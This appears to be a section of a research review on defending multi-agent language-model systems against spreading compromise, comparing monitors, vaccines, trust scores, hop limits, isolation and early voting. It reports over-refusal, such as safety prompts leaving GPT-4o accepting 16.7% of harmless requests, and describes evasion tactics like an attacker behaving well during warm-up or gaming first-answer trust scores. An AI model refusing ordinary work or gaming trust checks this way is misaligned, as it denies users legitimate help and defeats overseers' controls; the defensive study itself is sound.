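IntegrityGuard, the defence that Rahman and colleagues tested in their simulated finance company, also blocks bad output before other agents can adopt it. A language model reads an agent's task, tool calls, tool results and final answer, then checks whether the agent worked on the wrong subject (such as a different account), contradicted its own tool results, or followed a planted instruction. If it finds a problem that the agent hasn't already reported, it blocks the answer.

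The table compares IntegrityGuard with no defence. Benign utility is the share of harmless requests that the system still handles correctly.

| Kind of compromise | Attack success | Benign utility | Increase in token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 58% → 25% | 100% → 67% | 80% |
| Colluding specialists | 69% → 12% | 98% → 60% | 51% |
| Shared corrupted information | 71% → 5% | 97% → 67% | 15% |
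| Delayed attack | 60% → 8% | 100% → 88% | 19% |

Under shared corruption, IntegrityGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but a third of harmless requests failed. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, IntegrityGuard would make about 450 harmless requests fail for each attack it stopped. That might be acceptable for large transfers if a person reviews the blocked ones, but hardly for routine account enquiries.

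The alternatives reduced benign utility less than IntegrityGuard but also stopped fewer attacks. Under shared corruption, LlamaFirewall reduced attack success to 50% and benign utility to 80%, while ToolSafe left them at 68% and 96%. Even with IntegrityGuard, attacks in which a compromised agent lowered a risk rating still succeeded half the time, down from 88%, perhaps because a rating is a judgement that no single tool result contradicts.

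IntegrityGuard would probably let the false audit through, because the research agent accurately reported what it had read and so its answer matches its evidence. The approved entry would pass the same test in the next round, because it is in the notes file. IntegrityGuard did well against shared corruption in the experiment, presumably because the corrupted information often contradicted something else in the agent's record.

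### Making agents more suspicious

An easier way to lower β is to tell agents to distrust strange messages, but they may then refuse useful ones. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent an instruction meant to cause an explosion and counted the runs that ended without an explosion.

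The researchers tested two defences. The first added safety instructions to each agent's prompt, and the second, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, which only encouraged agents to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to warn other agents. In a separate test, the researchers gave individual agents unusual but harmless requests.

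| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active instructions and active vaccines were almost equal on security, differing by only four runs out of 180, but the instructions made agents much less cooperative. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions became more common under the instructions.

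The vaccines seem to avoid the trade-off, although the passive one did not help GPT-4o mini, which still caused an explosion in half its runs. All the models tested are old. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together.

In one example, an active vaccine weakened a message as it travelled round a loop. A compromised agent called Edison sent Atlas a malicious instruction to mix chemicals, presented as an emergency order. Atlas told Bohr only that someone had reported an emergency and to stay alert. Bohr passed this caution back to Edison, so the message completed the loop without the instruction.

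Later work suggests that the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *ORBIT* (2026) tested a monitor on coding tasks at several thresholds. At a strict threshold, the monitor cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points. It also wrongly blocked at least one step in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried another approach and finished every task. Performance on harmless tasks fell by 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

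A stricter design can still reduce how much useful work agents complete. ORBIT also tested a dual-model defence, which separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that can act, on GPT-5.4 agents arranged in a star. The defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from only about 3% to zero, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. *ATrust* (2026) reports that fixed rules about which sources to trust also often block a lot of useful work in single agents.

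### Reviewer agents

A reviewer is supposed to raise the rate of correction, but it can't if it reads the same contaminated context as the other agents, as happened with Xie and colleagues' outdated notice. Self-reflection, which gives an agent no new evidence, produced a usable and uninfected result in only 6% of runs with persuasive framings.

The best response is to give the reviewer its own evidence. The lineage-graph defence allows a rough test of this, since its Speed setting skips outside verification and its Strict setting verifies every uncertain claim. Verification raised the share of uninfected runs from 58% to 85% in the star network when the claim appealed to authority. The gain was usually smaller elsewhere, and the overall average rose only from 89% to 94%. Outside evidence therefore seems most valuable where simpler checks fail.

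In the briefing team, the reviewing agent should receive the claim that the library passed an audit, without the notes or earlier approvals, and look for the audit report. It should be able to answer "unresolved", since a failed search doesn't prove that no report exists. It also needs the power to hold the claim back, because checks without that power had almost no effect.

This kind of review uses many tokens, but it doesn't have to cover every claim. Balanced verifies only claims from influential agents, and it got nearly the same results as Strict with about half the tokens.

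### Weighting agents by trust

A system can reduce how much attention other agents pay to an agent's messages instead of checking their content. Abedini and colleagues tested this with a central owner who gives agents some questions with known answers. The owner scores each agent's first answer, before any discussion, and attaches a trust score to that agent's messages. The other agents are prompted to follow the high-trust consensus instead of a simple majority.

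In the warm-up version, the owner sets the scores with ten questions at the start and then freezes them. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of questions during the main task.

Across five models, the attacker succeeded 22% of the time on average with no defence, 12% with sparse updates and 7% with a warm-up. But an attacker that behaved well during the warm-up then succeeded 73% of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B, this attacker's success rate rose from 9% without the warm-up to 95% with it. Combining the warm-up with sparse updates brought the average down to 22%, the same as with no defence.

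Agents can defer to trust scores even when the scores mislead them. In an experiment in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, a model saw reliability figures beside conflicting reports and chose the report rated more reliable in all 420 decisions, even when that report was wrong. So a trust score that an attacker can earn may be more dangerous than no score.

Another weakness, which Abedini and colleagues' adaptive attack didn't exploit, is that the owner scores only first answers. An attacker could keep a perfect score by answering every question correctly at first and then arguing for the wrong answer in the discussion. Scoring final answers as well would catch this, but it would also penalise the honest agents that the attacker had persuaded.

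Reducing attention to the attacker also helps less than we might expect when honest agents read one another. In the earlier example with two honest agents and one attacker, the honest agents reached a belief of 0.82 in the false claim. If they cut the attacker's share of their attention from a half to a tenth, they still reach 0.47, because they pay more attention to each other and amplify what gets through. Raising the weight on their own starting beliefs from 0.1 to 0.5 instead works better, lowering the final belief to 0.33. However, Abedini and colleagues warn that such stubbornness also makes it harder for agents to reach a legitimate consensus.

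### Limits, circuit breakers and isolation

A hop limit stops a message after it has passed between agents a set number of times. Support for hop limits is mostly theoretical. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proves that a cascade must end if it has a maximum depth and can't visit the same place twice. The proof is about reductions in trust that spread between software tools, but the same logic applies to messages. If a claim has a loop gain of 1.2, allowing only three returns limits the total effect to about 5.4 times the original.

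In Microsoft's relay game, a limit of five hops would have stopped the message from returning to the first agent. It would have prevented most of the model calls, but all six agents would still have received the malicious instructions. The false audit is harder to limit because the hop count has to stay with the claim when agents reword it or save it to a file. If the count restarts whenever an agent writes a new note, the claim can keep circulating indefinitely.

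Multi-agent systems often cap messages or model calls, usually as an engineering precaution. *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark for how agents route messages, stops starting new rounds after 2,048 messages. *POIROT* (2026), which uses agents to find the source of a failure, allows each agent eight model calls and then makes it vote. Neither paper tests its cap as a defence, and a forced vote could make a temporary mistake final. The action limits on Microsoft's platform did eventually stop the relay.

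Limiting how many agents can read each message is more useful than limiting messages per minute, which would slow a claim's spread but might not stop it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that making each agent ten times harder to compromise achieves nothing if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of adopting a claim. In a forum of 20 agents where everyone reads everything, one compromised agent converts 1.9 others on average. If only five agents can read each message, it converts 0.5 on average and the claim dies out.

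The same paper recommends circuit breakers modelled on trading halts in financial markets. A halt gives people time to respond, but it doesn't remove anything from memory. If the briefing team stops for an hour and restarts with the same notes file, the false audit is still there. An attacker could also trigger halts to keep the team from working. Xie and colleagues' defence includes a small circuit breaker, which ends repeated rejections of the same claim, but they didn't test it separately.

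Isolation has more experimental support. In tests, G-Safeguard reduced the spread of malicious output by cutting off suspicious agents. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested two ways to limit leaks of sensitive information: dividing the information between agents and adding a guardian agent. These reduced excessive disclosure by 20–50% but added messages and delay. Jing and colleagues recommend separate memories and privileges for agents more generally, but their survey doesn't test either.

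Removing a few links between agents may not be enough to limit the spread of a false claim. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility*, a false claim in a group of six agents reached a third of the other agents whether each agent was connected to all five others or to only four. With two connections each, it reached 20%. Four connections were probably enough for the claim to reach every agent that would accept it.

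The most precise form of isolation for the false audit is to stop the research agent from reading approved claims. This would break the loop without affecting the rest of the work, but the research agent would no longer see corrections either. It may be better to let the research agent read only the entries that the reviewing agent has checked against an outside source.

### Voting before discussion

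Majority voting can offer some protection because one compromised agent has only one vote, but it depends on how many agents are compromised when the group decides. A classical result about Byzantine faults, in which some members of a group send false or contradictory messages, is that without signed messages, honest members can always reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the group is faulty. If a trusted counter collects the votes, a simple majority can tolerate faults in almost half the group. Staying within these limits does not guarantee that the honest majority is right.

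Discussion can push a group past these limits. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was one of six agents, or 17% of the group. When it was at the hub of a star network, it turned 65% of the correct answers into wrong ones on average, or about three of the five honest agents' answers. With the attacker's own vote, about four of the six votes were wrong. The agents it persuaded followed the rules and voted for the answers they had reached, but their votes had the same effect as faulty ones.

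The best defence is to collect votes before the discussion starts and keep them hidden until everyone has voted. In the cases that count towards the attacker's success, the honest agents had the right answer before they heard from anyone. If all five did, an early vote would have favoured that answer five to one. In the contagion model, an early vote removes all the connections between agents until the decision is made.

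Early voting can't help if the agents were wrong from the start. If all six agents had read the vendor's page, or ran on the same model and made the same mistake, they could vote unanimously for the false audit. Early voting also gives up the benefits of discussion. In Qu and colleagues' tests, peers who agreed on the right answer helped models fix some of their mistakes.

A system could keep both by having the agents vote secretly, discuss, and vote again. If the majority answer changes, someone checks the new answer against outside evidence before acting on it. A good argument could still win, but a persuasive attacker could no longer change the decision through discussion alone.
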